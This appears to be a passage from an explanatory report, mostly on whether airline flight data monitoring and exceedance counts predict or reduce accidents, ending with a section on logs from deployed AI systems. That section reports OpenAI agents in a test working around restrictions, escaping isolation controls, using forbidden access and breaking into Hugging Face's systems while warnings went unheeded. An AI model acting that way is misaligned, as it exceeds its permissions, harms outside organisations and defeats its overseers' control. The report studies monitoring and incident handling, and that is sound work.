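| Stall warnings (1 in 10,000 leads to an accident) | 10 | 20 |
| All events | 1,010 | 520 |
| Expected accidents | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |

The total number of events fell by almost half, but the expected number of accidents rose by a quarter. The airline could avoid mistaking the drop in events for an improvement in safety by tracking each kind of event separately, but it would still need to know how often each kind leads to an accident.

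Even a genuine precursor may account for only a minority of accidents. Suppose that 3% of approaches are unstable, and that an unstable approach is ten times as likely as a stable one to end in a runway overrun. If the risk on a stable approach is one in a million, a million approaches would lead on average to 0.97 overruns after stable approaches and 0.30 after unstable ones. Making every approach stable would reduce overruns by about 21%.

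Whether fewer events of one kind mean fewer accidents of that kind also depends on the initial safety margin. Oster and Zorn (1989), in *Incident Data and Aviation Safety*, describe two views of how losing margin affects safety. On the threshold view, losing some margin does no harm until little is left, so a bridge four times as strong as necessary is in practice as safe as one five times as strong. On the continuum view, any loss of margin makes an accident slightly more likely, as when an aircraft flies with one backup system fewer. They think aviation contains margins of both kinds. Landing 100 metres farther along a four-kilometre runway probably uses up margin that the crew did not need, but on a short, wet runway the crew needs that margin.

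### How many flights a test would need

An airline that compares its exceedance rates with its own accident record will probably learn little, because losses are rare. In 1997, safety planners worked with a rate of about two aircraft losses per million departures. At that rate, the expected number of losses in the Cranfield study's 123,140 flights is about 0.25, so an average airline would have a 78% chance of losing no aircraft over that many flights. An airline twice as dangerous would have a 61% chance, and an airline half as dangerous would have an 88% chance. A record without losses is therefore likely in all three cases and does little to distinguish between them.

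A longer record would help, but an airline would need about 1.5 million flights without a loss to be 95% confident that its loss rate is no higher than two per million. That number is about three divided by the rate, and an airline with exactly that rate would fly that many flights without a loss only 5% of the time. The Cranfield airline flew about 124,000 flights a year before the pandemic, so it would need about 12 years at that pace.

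The requirement grows as flying becomes safer. Barnett and Czerwinski, in *Airline Health and Safety*, counted the equivalent of 6.40 crashes with no survivors in 83 million flights by seven US airlines from 1983 to 2002, or one per 13 million flights. They weighted each crash by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that killed half of them counted as 0.5. The next table repeats the calculation for their rate and for an illustrative rate one-tenth of the 1997 figure.

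| Assumed rate | Expected in 123,140 flights | Loss-free flights needed | Years at 124,000 flights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per million | 0.25 | 1.5 million | 12 |
| 0.2 per million | 0.025 | 15 million | 120 |
| 1 per 13 million | 0.009 | 39 million | About 310 |

All this would establish only that the airline's loss rate is below a certain level. To test the link with exceedances, researchers would have to compare airlines. Suppose that airlines with high exceedance rates lose two aircraft per million flights and those with low rates lose one. A study would need roughly 23 million flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If both loss rates were a tenth as high, it would need ten times as many.

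Researchers can study more accidents by including milder ones. *Absolute Zero* (Darby, 2012) gives a rate of 0.314 accidents per 100,000 departures for large US scheduled airlines in 2011, when none of them had a fatal accident. At that rate the Cranfield airline would expect 0.39 accidents, compared with 0.25 losses, but the accidents would include much less serious events. The 915 accidents in one study by the risk researcher Peter Madsen ranged from fatal crashes to an aircraft struck by a baggage cart, according to Brigham Young University, where he worked. An airline's rate of unstable approaches probably has little to do with how often baggage carts hit its aircraft.

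### Comparisons between airlines

Several researchers compared American airlines' incident and accident rates in the 1980s and 1990s. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, which summarises this research, describes a 1988 study by the consultancy GRA that found no relationship between the two rates. GRA did find that smaller airlines with more accidents also faced more enforcement action from the FAA. But it was unclear whether airlines had accidents because they broke rules, or whether the FAA found more violations because an accident had drawn its attention.

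Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained a stranger result. For major US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996, he calculated how closely several rates of non-fatal events tracked the risk that a passenger would die. If the triangle held across airlines, the correlations would be positive, and they would probably be stronger for more serious events. They were negative and moved further from zero as he left out the less serious events:

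- incidents: −0.10
- accidents and incidents together: −0.21
- accidents only: −0.29
- serious accidents only: −0.34

The FAA's summary warns against taking these numbers literally. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Barnett's figures are therefore consistent with no relationship, or with a modest positive one hidden by chance.

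A few crashes determine an airline's death rate, so chance affects it heavily. The FAA's summary ranks eight airlines by passenger death risk over three overlapping decades. A different airline came first each time, and each of those three airlines was in the bottom half in the other two decades. If these rankings were mostly luck, even an exceedance rate that perfectly measured each airline's underlying safety would have matched them poorly.

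Barnett and Czerwinski found similar scatter. US Airways had 2.46 of the 6.40 full crashes, compared with 1.02 expected from its share of flights. Southwest had none, compared with 0.82 expected. Chance could easily explain such differences, but they point out that this does not make it the right explanation. Similarly, most studies that found no link between incidents and accidents were too small to rule one out.

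Statistical links are easier to find when accidents are more common and airlines differ more from one another. Biggs and colleagues studied 21 Canadian airlines that had 44 accidents in 3.8 million departures between 1983 and 1988. Airlines that flew small aircraft had 4.8 accidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 1.5 for medium aircraft and 0.6 for large ones. Among the airlines with large aircraft, those in financial trouble had a rate of 2.2, while the others had a rate of 0.2.

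The researchers then tested their profit measure on new data for three large airlines in 1988. The two less profitable ones had 1.17 accidents per 100,000 departures, almost exactly the 1.2 expected from the earlier data, though the researchers called the match partly a coincidence. None of their measures describes how crews flew, because they did not have enough information about pilots. Their work therefore supports using measurable features of an airline to predict accidents, but it does not show whether exceedances predict them.

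### What the incident counts measured

Biggs and colleagues offer two explanations for why earlier American studies found little correlation between incidents and accidents. One is poor data, since people judge for themselves what counts as an incident. The other is that airlines correct the problems that incidents reveal, and so have fewer accidents.

The data on mid-air collisions illustrate the first explanation. In 1990 the FAA found that airports with more traffic had more near mid-air collisions, but it found no statistically significant link between these near misses and collisions. An event counted as a near miss if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, or if a crew member said there had been a danger of collision. Pilots had to judge the distance themselves in an instant, and some were probably more willing to report than others.

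Automatic counting removes the judgement, but introducing it can itself raise the count. According to Oster and Zorn, American controllers reported 723 cases in 1983 in which they had let aircraft come closer than the rules allowed. In 1984 traffic rose by only 8%, but the count rose to 1,888, largely because a new computer program, which controllers called the "snitch patch", began recording such cases automatically at the centres that handle cruising traffic.

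Controllers responded by keeping aircraft much farther apart than the required five miles. From 1986, new software could draw a five-mile ring around each aircraft on the screen, and the number of errors fell. Anecdotal evidence suggests that controllers then let aircraft fly closer together again. A researcher who used these counts to predict collisions would have concluded that the danger more than doubled in a year and then fell by about a third, although much of the change came from how the FAA counted errors and how controllers avoided the limit. Pilots could distort exceedance rates in the same way if they fly to avoid triggering a flag.

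### Do airlines learn from near misses?

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied the second explanation, that airlines learn from their incidents, in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*. They fitted a fixed-effects Poisson regression to data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. A Poisson regression suits counts of rare events because it estimates how each factor raises or lowers the expected number. The fixed effects give each airline its own baseline, so the model compares an airline with itself at different times rather than a small regional operator with a large international one.

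Airlines became safer after accidents, both their own and other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from near misses that belonged to a recognised category known to have caused accidents before.

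If that is right, counts of near misses are ambiguous. An airline that has many obvious near misses may be dangerous, but if it acts on them it may have fewer accidents the next year than an airline that had none. The two effects could cancel out in a simple comparison of airlines. The fixed effects remove lasting differences between airlines, but not changes that happen at the same time, such as new aircraft or extra training. The study also shows only how airlines responded to particular kinds of event, not whether an airline's total number of events predicts its accidents.

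Madsen and colleagues also cite a month of radar data from taxiways at four American airports, which recorded how often aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had 21 such cases and Memphis 5, but Atlanta had far more aircraft passing near each other. Per 100,000 encounters, the rates were about 8 at Atlanta and 30 at Memphis. No aircraft collided on the taxiways at any of the four airports. A high rate might therefore mean that an airport is dangerous, or that its controllers and pilots are good at moving aircraft close together. Memphis's rate is also unreliable because it is based on only five cases.

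The crash of Southwest Flight 1455 involved a risk that people had grown used to. On 5 March 2000 the Boeing 737 landed at Burbank, California, after the kind of steep, fast approach that pilots call a "slam dunk". It crashed through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Such approaches had worked before, although the runway was fairly short for a 737. Flight data monitoring could have counted these approaches, but airlines would have learned from the count only if somebody had recognised that it mattered.

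### From ordinary landings to an accident probability

Researchers can calculate how often ordinary variations would combine to cause an accident, without waiting for accidents to happen. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have built models that do this for runway overruns. An invented example with only three varying quantities shows how the method works.

The aircraft lands on a runway 3,000 metres long. It uses the distance from the start of the runway to the touchdown point, the distance it covers in the two seconds before the crew brake, and the braking distance, which is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate. Recordings show how often each value occurs, and this example simplifies them to three values per quantity.

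| | Usual | Less common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touchdown point | 450 m (90%) | 750 m (9%) | 1,000 m (1%) |
| Speed at touchdown, in metres per second | 70 (90%) | 75 (9%) | 80 (1%) |
| Braking, in metres per second, per second | 2.0 (99%) | 1.6 (0.99%) | 1.2 (0.01%) |

A usual landing takes 450 + 140 + 1,225 = 1,815 metres, which leaves almost 1,200 metres of runway. No single rare value causes an overrun. The aircraft needs 2,365 metres with the rare touchdown point, 2,210 with the rare speed and 2,632 with the worst braking. But with both the rare speed and the worst braking, it needs 3,277 metres, which is longer than the runway.

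Seven of the 27 combinations need more than 3,000 metres. If the three quantities are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of its three percentages, and the seven probabilities add up to 3.8 overruns per million landings. An airline that had never had an overrun could calculate this number from its ordinary flights.

The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the factors are independent. An aircraft that arrives too fast tends to float above the runway, so fast landings are often long. Suppose that half of the landings at the rare speed also touch down at 1,000 metres, while the percentages in the table stay the same. The probability of an overrun then rises from 3.8 to about 50 per million, because a fast, long landing needs only moderately poor braking to overrun. Airlines can measure this link because the recorder stores both values for the same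 flight, but they would miss it if they kept only a separate distribution for each value.

The estimated risk also depends heavily on the frequency of rare values, which is the least certain number in the model. In the example, the worst braking happens on one landing in 10,000. An airline that studied 8,000 landings, as van Es did, would have a 45% chance of never seeing it. If the true frequency were three in 10,000, the airline would still have a 9% chance of never seeing it, but the risk of an overrun would be about 9 per million instead of 3.8.

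Researchers often estimate how frequently rare values occur by fitting a smooth curve to the values they have. The estimate depends on the choice of curve. In van Es's 8,000 landings, touchdown loads averaged 1.26 g, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.11. A bell-shaped curve with those values would put about 8 of the landings at 1.6 g or more, but there were 25. The same curve gives a load of 2.0 g or more on about one landing in 100 billion, which is implausibly rare. Curves with heavier tails fit such data better, but several of them may fit 8,000 landings equally well and still give very different estimates for the one-in-a-million landing.

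Airlines can check parts of such a model against past landings. They can enter the recorded touchdown point, speed and braking and see whether the model correctly predicts where the aircraft stopped. They can also compare the predicted and actual shares of landings that had less than, say, 500 metres of runway left. The final overrun probability is harder to check because overruns are so rare that a check would need records from many airlines. A model that passes the first two checks is probably good at ranking runways or types of landing by risk, even if its estimate for each is several times too high or too low.

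### Predicting the exceedance instead

Machine learning has mostly not solved the problem of predicting accidents from exceedance rates, because the algorithms have few accidents to learn from. Many recent papers train a model to predict an exceedance, such as a hard landing, from the last part of the approach. Such a model could warn a crew in time to go around, but even if it predicted every hard landing, the airline still could not use it to estimate how many accidents to expect.

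Earlier research has the same limitation. Oehling and Barry describe a 2011 study by Smart, who analysed 1,518 flights by one aircraft type into one airport. His algorithm reproduced 84% of the results of conventional monitoring. This suggests it had learned much the same distinctions as the people who set the limits, but if a limit was badly placed, agreeing with it would still count as success. Oehling and Barry used a better standard by having pilots judge the flights their own algorithm flagged. Pilots can recognise a dangerous approach that no limit covers, but they too estimate risk from experience, and few have been in an accident.

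### What would justify a severity score

If different events carry different risks, an airline should not simply add them up. Nichanian and colleagues therefore combined the number and severity of events into one indicator. For each kind of event, they multiplied the monthly frequency by the square of the monthly severity index. They gave severity more weight because they considered reducing it more important than reducing the number of events, and they cited a 2007 article in a PIA air safety publication for that view.

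Squaring is a strong assumption, because the choice of power can decide which problem looks worse. The next table compares two invented problems.

| Calculation | 100 events that score 30 | 10 events that score 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Score × number | 3,000 | 900 |
| Score squared × number | 90,000 | 81,000 |
| Score cubed × number | 2,700,000 | 7,290,000 |

Squaring the scores ranks the frequent, mild events slightly ahead of the severe ones, while cubing them puts the severe events first. A safety manager has no accident data to support choosing one method over the other.

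Squaring also assumes that scores are comparable across event types, but the airline calculated its index with a different algorithm for each type. After squaring, a landing at 2.3 g (score 120) counts 44% more than a hard terrain warning (score 100). The index does not measure how likely either event is to lead to an accident or how severe that accident would be, so it does not justify the extra weight.

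If the monthly severity index is an average, as the description suggests, the indicator has another fault, because an additional event can lower it. A month with a single event that scores 100 gets 10,000. A second, mild event that scores 10 lowers the average to 55 and the indicator to 6,050, so the airline appears safer. Squaring each score before adding them up would avoid this, since the month with both events would then get 10,100.

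The FAA's method of grading controllers' errors in the 1980s had a clearer physical basis, because two aircraft can collide only if they are close both horizontally and vertically. It gave up to ten points each for horizontal and vertical closeness. An error was "major" only if it scored all twenty, which required less than half a mile horizontally and less than 500 feet vertically. In 1987, seven of the 820 errors at the centres that handle cruising traffic were major. But the FAA chose the points by judgement, and the grades did not measure how much more dangerous a major error was than a moderate one.

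A physical model could supply that missing number, at least for some events. In the overrun example with independent quantities, the risk is 1 in a million for a landing at 450 metres, 10 in a million at 750 metres and about 200 in a million at 1,000 metres. If an airline scored the 750-metre and 1,000-metre landings at 50 and 100 and then squared the scores, it would give the longer one four times the weight, but the model puts its risk about 20 times higher. The right weight also depends on the runway. On a runway 4,000 metres long, none of the 27 combinations would lead to an overrun, so the same long landing should get almost no weight. The European forum found that an airline had not allowed for this when grading its landings at Dubai and New Delhi.

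## Programme evaluations: did airlines with monitoring become safer?

Exceedance rates are an uncertain guide to accidents, so an airline can cut its exceedances without becoming safer. The weakest evidence that monitoring works is praise from the people who run the programme. A documented correction, such as a redesigned approach, is stronger. A fall in exceedances is stronger still if the airline counted them the same way throughout, and a lower accident rate than comparable airlines would be the best evidence. Most published claims rest on praise or documented corrections.

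### Satisfied users

In 1997 GAO based its case that monitoring improves safety on what airlines told it. The European, Asian and American airlines that had programmes all supported them. ICAO official Michel Béland told Flight Safety Digest in 2004 that the airlines with the longest experience called monitoring the best safety programme they had ever had. Robert Vandel of the Flight Safety Foundation said that everyone he had met from an airline with a programme praised it.

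This unanimity is limited evidence, because the people who spoke for the airlines often ran the programmes. The airlines' actions are slightly better evidence. By June 2004 the FAA had approved 14 programmes, and no airline had permanently abandoned one. Airlines evidently thought monitoring was worth its cost, though not necessarily for safety reasons.

Regulators were also confident in monitoring before they had measured much of its effect. In May 2008, AIN's *Monitoring flight data helps improve aviation safety* (2008) reported that Britain's CAA thought monitoring could make safety management "more effective than traditional means of audit or inspection". That August, more than three years after monitoring became compulsory, the CAA was still collecting the information it needed to judge British programmes. Its form for airlines, *FDM Principles Audit Checklist* (2008), mentions a planned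 report on their effectiveness.

### The 1997 savings estimates

The FAA's contractor, Universal Technical Resource Services, estimated what monitoring would cost and save an airline each year. The last column of the table is calculated from those estimates.

| Aircraft | Cost of the programme | Saved on fuel | Saved on engines | Saved on accidents | Net saving | Cut in accident costs needed to cover the programme without other savings |
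|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $483,500 | $145,800 | $300,000 | $49,500 | $11,800 | 9.8% |
| 50 | $759,000 | $486,000 | $1,000,000 | $165,000 | $892,000 | 4.6% |
| 100 | $1,267,000 | $972,000 | $2,000,000 | $330,000 | $2,035,000 | 3.8% |

For 50 aircraft, safety accounts for only a tenth of the $1.65 million in savings. The contractor assumed that airlines lost two aircraft per million departures at $150 million each, or $300 per departure, and that monitoring would cut that cost by 1%, or $3 per departure. The safety savings in the table correspond to about 1,100 departures per aircraft a year.

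The 1% was hypothetical, so the estimate cannot be evidence that monitoring prevents accidents. The contractor also assumed savings of 0.5% on fuel and 1% on engine maintenance, although it had discussed these figures with an airline in the demonstration project. GAO could not verify any of the figures because the contractor had not finished its study.

The last column shows the share of accident costs that monitoring would have to prevent to break even if it saved nothing on fuel or engines. For an airline with 50 aircraft, that share is 4.6%, which seems achievable. If aircraft losses were a tenth as common, the same programme would have to prevent 46%. As flying becomes safer, monitoring gets harder to justify by the accidents it prevents, even if it prevents the same share of them.

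More recent commercial claims are no easier to check. GE Aerospace, which sells monitoring services, advertises that data "helps reduce safety incidents by 9%" and that training based on flight data could save $82 million a year. It puts the total cost of the relevant accidents and incidents at $915 million in 2018. Nine per cent of that is $82 million, so the two figures appear to be the same claim.

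TAM, a Brazilian airline that started monitoring in 2002, reported two years later that it had saved about 25% on insurance premiums. Flight Safety Foundation says insurers tend to base premiums on an airline's past losses, though a better safety standard may also lower them over time. TAM's saving may therefore reflect a period without a major loss, or the insurer's belief in monitoring, rather than a measured fall in risk.

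### Corrections that airlines traced to their data

The best documented correction that GAO describes involved a runway where one airline's aircraft descended too fast significantly more often than at other runways. The airline attributed this to an approach that air traffic control had set too high, and the FAA changed the approach after seeing the findings.

This is good evidence that monitoring can find a hazard. Comparison with the other runways makes it unlikely that the airline's pilots were simply careless, and the high approach explains the steep descents. The airline had already suspected the problem, so the data mainly confirmed it and gave the airline something to show the FAA. However, GAO does not name the airport or give the number of exceedances before or after the change. Descents probably became gentler, but GAO does not report by how much.

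One airline found that pilots were raising the nose of a new aircraft model too far at take-off and changed its training before a tail hit the runway. TAM found that one arrival procedure in Brazil required crews to descend 6,000 feet in five minutes, and the authority changed the procedure. TAM also found that helicopters were causing collision alerts near the end of an approach, which led to a separate helicopter corridor and a new control tower frequency.

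In 1998 the Flight Safety Foundation's staff interviewed US airlines for their reprint of the GAO report. At Continental, monitoring had revealed flights that exceeded an aircraft's maximum approved speed. The manufacturer required an inspection if the excess was 15 knots or more, and Al Baldwin, who managed the programme, said maintenance staff would not have known to inspect those aircraft without the monitoring. Finding aircraft that were due for inspection is a benefit that can be shown without accident statistics.

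United's experience shows why airlines should investigate before making corrections. Its data from Mexico City seemed to show many aircraft straying from the glide path, the radio beam that guides them down to the runway. On further review, the crews had been flying normal visual approaches. If United had changed the event definition without recording the change, its exceedances would have fallen and it might have seemed to solve a safety problem.

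### When the worst airport improves

Continental also listed the ten airports where its crews flew the most unstable approaches. One was far worse than the rest. The airline published articles about how to fly these approaches, covered them in regular training and put warnings on the charts for five of them. A year later the worst airport had dropped off the list.

Baldwin gave no rates, and an airport chosen because it is the worst will often improve without any help. Suppose an airline lands 200 times a year at each of 100 airports, and each approach has a 3% chance of being unstable. The average airport would have six unstable approaches a year, but the worst would typically have 12 or 13 by chance. The next year that airport would probably have about six, so any action the airline had taken there would appear to have halved the number.

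Chance is a weaker explanation at Continental because the worst airport stood out clearly. To rule it out, the airline could have warned crews about five of the ten airports, chosen at random, and compared them with the other five a year later. But this would have delayed a warning that the airline thought crews needed.

The airline that raised the take-off climb speed of its new turboprops had a stronger result. Its stall warnings fell to zero within eight months, and the higher speed addressed a cause visible in the recordings.

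### An 82% fall in serious events

TAM reported one of the largest improvements. Its software sorted exceedances into three levels, and the captain had to review every event at the highest level with designated company pilots. According to the airline's flight safety officer, the programme had reduced these events by 82% by May 2004. He did not give the number of events or flights.

Either better flying or better software could explain the fall. At the airline that Oehling and Barry studied, review pilots rejected 77% of high-severity events, mostly as false alarms. If a new programme began with a similar share of false events and then removed them, its reported events would fall by about 77% with no change in how anyone flew. TAM could have tested this by applying its 2004 definitions to its 2002 recordings, if it had kept those recordings.

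In July 2007 a TAM Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Congonhas airport in São Paulo, killing 199 people. Neither one crash nor several years without one could establish whether the programme worked, but an 82% fall in recorded events does not show that the risk of an accident fell by 82%.

### Feedback to individual pilots

In 1974 Air France reached an agreement with its pilots' unions on using flight data, but until 1987 its policy was not to discuss with crews why an event had occurred. It then introduced a trusted third party who could speak to crews confidentially. Bertrand de Courville, the airline's head of safety, strongly believed that monitoring had directly improved safety, and said it also made crews more self-disciplined. When he spoke about the programme in 2004, he gave no comparison of exceedance rates before and after 1987, which could have helped separate the effect of talking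 to pilots from the effect of recording their flights.

A randomised trial would be better, and a large airline could run one. Suppose 400 captains each fly 200 approaches a year, and 3% are unstable. The airline sends half of the captains, chosen at random, monthly summaries of their approaches. If the summaries had no effect, each group would fly about 1,200 unstable approaches. If the captains who received summaries flew only 1,000, chance would be an unlikely explanation, even if some captains are consistently better than others.

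The trial would probably understate the effect, because captains talk to each other and the same first officers fly with both groups. It would also not show whether captains had become better pilots or had only learned to stay inside the limits. To find that out, the airline would have to look at measurements that the summaries left out.

### Pooled data and the helicopter trial

An airline that flies to an airport twice a day may not notice that collision alerts there are unusually common. In the early 2000s several American airlines, with the agreement of the pilots' unions, let a contractor combine their data. The analysis found airspace "hot spots" with unusually many alerts and resolution advisories. John O'Brien of the Air Line Pilots Association described the result to Flight Safety Digest, but he did not say whether anyone had changed the airspace or whether advisories had decreased.

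In 2007 the FAA began a permanent programme of this kind, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines flight data and voluntary reports from many airlines. Pooling the data makes it easier to find hazards and to evaluate corrections. If the FAA redesigns an approach, analysts can compare events per 10,000 flights before and after the change for every participating airline that uses the runway.

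Pooled data are much less useful for finding out which airlines are safer. The Flight Safety Foundation's 1993 study recommended removing airlines' names from any data that went to the government, to prevent misleading comparisons. Without that protection, airlines might not share data. But researchers cannot test whether monitoring programmes work unless they know at least which flights came from airlines with long-established programmes.

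The helicopter monitoring that Larder and colleagues had argued for went ahead as a trial on a few Super Pumas flying to North Sea oil and gas platforms. A trial that small can show that the equipment works in a helicopter and that analysts find hazards crews have not reported, but it cannot measure an effect on accidents. At one accident per 100,000 flight hours, five helicopters each flying 1,000 hours a year would have an accident about once in 20 years.

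### Were monitored airlines safer?

Stuart Matthews, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, made the strongest claim about accidents. He told Flight Safety Digest in 2004 that, according to data published in 1996, the airlines that had used monitoring longest had the lowest accident rates. He did not say who published the data, which airlines they covered or how large the difference was, so the claim should not count for much until someone finds the original figures.

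Even if airlines with monitoring were safer, monitoring may not have been the cause. The early adopters included British Airways, Lufthansa, KLM and Japan Airlines, which were large and well funded. Higgins (1987), in *Airline Safety*, estimated the risk of death for passengers on 157 airlines over ten years and found that large international flag carriers were significantly safer than small international airlines. Most of the early adopters were large flag carriers, so they would probably have had better records than the average airline even without monitoring.

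The main established American airlines were also in Higgins's safer group, although almost none of them monitored their flights at the time. An older study of 58 airlines, also called *Airline Safety*, found that American domestic airlines had an excellent record compared with others. A researcher comparing countries in the 1980s might therefore have reached the equally unreliable conclusion that monitoring made no difference or even did harm. Such comparisons are unreliable because the countries also differed in their airports, air traffic control and weather.

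Comparing similar airlines would remove many of these differences but leave too few accidents to analyse. In 1988 GAO found no statistically significant differences in accident rates among similar airlines, because accidents were so rare. Dissimilar airlines do have measurably different records, but they differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one cause.

The contract for the FAA's demonstration project called for an assessment of how well monitoring improved safety. But the FAA chose airlines partly for their financial stability, their managers' commitment and the resources they could offer, so they were probably safer than average to begin with. The project was also small. At the rate the contractor assumed, three groups of 15 aircraft would have flown only about 150,000 departures in three years, with an expected 0.3 aircraft losses.

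### Everything else that changed

Comparing an airline's safety record before and after it started monitoring is difficult because other safety measures changed around the same time. From the late 1990s, airlines fitted improved terrain warning systems, which compare the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and warn crews earlier. Many airlines also improved how they trained pilots to work together. If controlled flight into terrain became rarer after an airline began monitoring, the new warnings may account for most of the improvement.

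New aircraft are another explanation. According to Airbus' *Hull Losses*, the newest generation of jets had 0.10 losses per million flights in 2025, less than a third of the previous generation's rate. Airbus, which sells these aircraft, credits their technology, but newer aircraft may also fly for better-run airlines. The first American programmes put recorders on their most modern aircraft and generally left out the old ones, so a comparison of monitored and unmonitored aircraft within one airline would have favoured monitoring from the start.

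Some errors may instead understate the benefits of monitoring. When the FAA lowered the approach that had caused steep descents, every airline that used the runway benefited, including those without a programme. A comparison between airlines with and without programmes would miss that benefit because both groups' records would improve.

Since 2005 there have also been few large airlines without monitoring left to compare, except in the United States, where monitoring remained voluntary. Airlines without programmes are now mostly small, and many fly older aircraft to less well-equipped airports.

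### Using the rules as an experiment

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying cases where a rule, rather than the airline, decided who monitored. France made monitoring compulsory in 2000 and most of Europe did so in 2005, so a study could test whether French airlines improved more than their neighbours between those years. It would need accident or incident records from before 2000 to check that the two groups had been following similar trends. It would also have to focus on airlines that started monitoring because of the law, since Air France's programme was already 26 years old in 2000 and de Courville said that nothing really changed for French pilots or airlines that year.

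The 27,000 kg weight limit allows another comparison. The ATR 72 is below it, while the Dash 8 Q400, a turboprop that does similar work, can weigh more than 29,000 kg. If monitoring improves flying, crews of aircraft just above the limit should fly better than crews of aircraft just below it, after allowing for differences unrelated to the rule. But few types are close to the limit, and some airlines may monitor lighter aircraft voluntarily, so researchers would have to find out which airlines do.

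They would also need a measure available for aircraft on both sides of the limit, which rules out exceedances because they are not recorded for unmonitored aircraft. Ground radar covers both groups, and EUROCONTROL has used it to compare how airline and business jet crews responded to resolution advisories. Researchers could use it to estimate how many turboprops approach too fast. If 20% of unmonitored approaches and 18% of monitored ones were too fast, about 6,000 approaches in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would need somewhat more because each pilot flies many of the approaches. Comparing accidents instead would take millions of flights.

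Researchers may soon be able to make a cleaner comparison. From 2027, ICAO's standard will apply to new ATR 72s but not to those already flying, which would allow a comparison of aircraft of the same type on the same routes. Because pilots who fly both old and new aircraft at one airline would carry their habits from one to the other, the most informative comparison would be between airlines that buy new ATR 72s and airlines that keep only their old ones. Airlines that can afford new aircraft may be better run, so researchers would need to measure both groups before and after 2027.

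## Records from deployed AI systems: what logs showed and what others reported

Companies that develop AI systems also have both automatic records and reports from people. Their servers can log each request and the system's answer. They can also log every action taken by an agent, which is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, for example by running code or searching the web. Users, victims and outside researchers can report problems, and some laws require developers to report them too.

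The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the summer of 2026, its agents entered other organisations' systems without permission. They were working on tests or research inside the company and had fewer safeguards than customers' versions, so they are an imperfect guide to products in ordinary use.

### How developers read their own logs

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search that text. OpenAI uses AI monitors to flag signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around safeguards in this text and in the record of the models' actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this monitoring already covered many of its training runs and most use of coding agents by its staff before July 2026. AiNews reports that, according to the company, many kinds of misbehaviour rarely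 appear in controlled tests and tend to emerge in long sessions with real tools, which is one reason to monitor agents at work.

In a passage that the newsletter thezvi quotes, OpenAI describes an internal model that could work on one task for a long time. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around it. Because OpenAI had limited the model's use and was monitoring it, the company could pause access, write new tests based on what it had seen, and then restore access.

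Developers can also search ordinary conversations for faults that no user has reported. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI describes looking for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. AI judges read these conversations, and the company groups the faults they find by theme. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. Some users had described the problem or changed their tone, but the judges also found faults that users seemed not to have noticed.

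A factor of two helps reviewers choose which conversations to read, but most of the breaches may be in the others. Suppose, for example, that the mood worsens in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that 2% of those and 1% of the rest contain a breach. Reviewers who read only the 5,000 would find 100 breaches and miss 950. Outsiders cannot work out either percentage from OpenAI's ratio, so they cannot tell how often the models break the rules. They also cannot repeat the analysis without users' private conversations, and the result depends on how often the AI judges are right.

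### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. Suppliers must also analyse how their systems perform in use and report serious incidents to the national authority. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. Suppliers usually have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

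Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most categories of incident in the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases the risk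 of a catastrophe. An agent that copied files from a government website without hurting anyone would probably not qualify.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had by then told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. During a cybersecurity test, they had got past the controls meant to isolate them and had entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

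OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What someone noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
| 27 June | Security software flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to the test and let the test continue |
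| 5 July | Monitoring flagged an outage that the agents had caused | Staff repaired the affected service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | Security software flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

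Hugging Face therefore noticed the intrusion first, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to recognise the agents as its own. But OpenAI's software had flagged the agents twice before they got that far, so this was closer to an ignored finding than to missing data. Axios likewise concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

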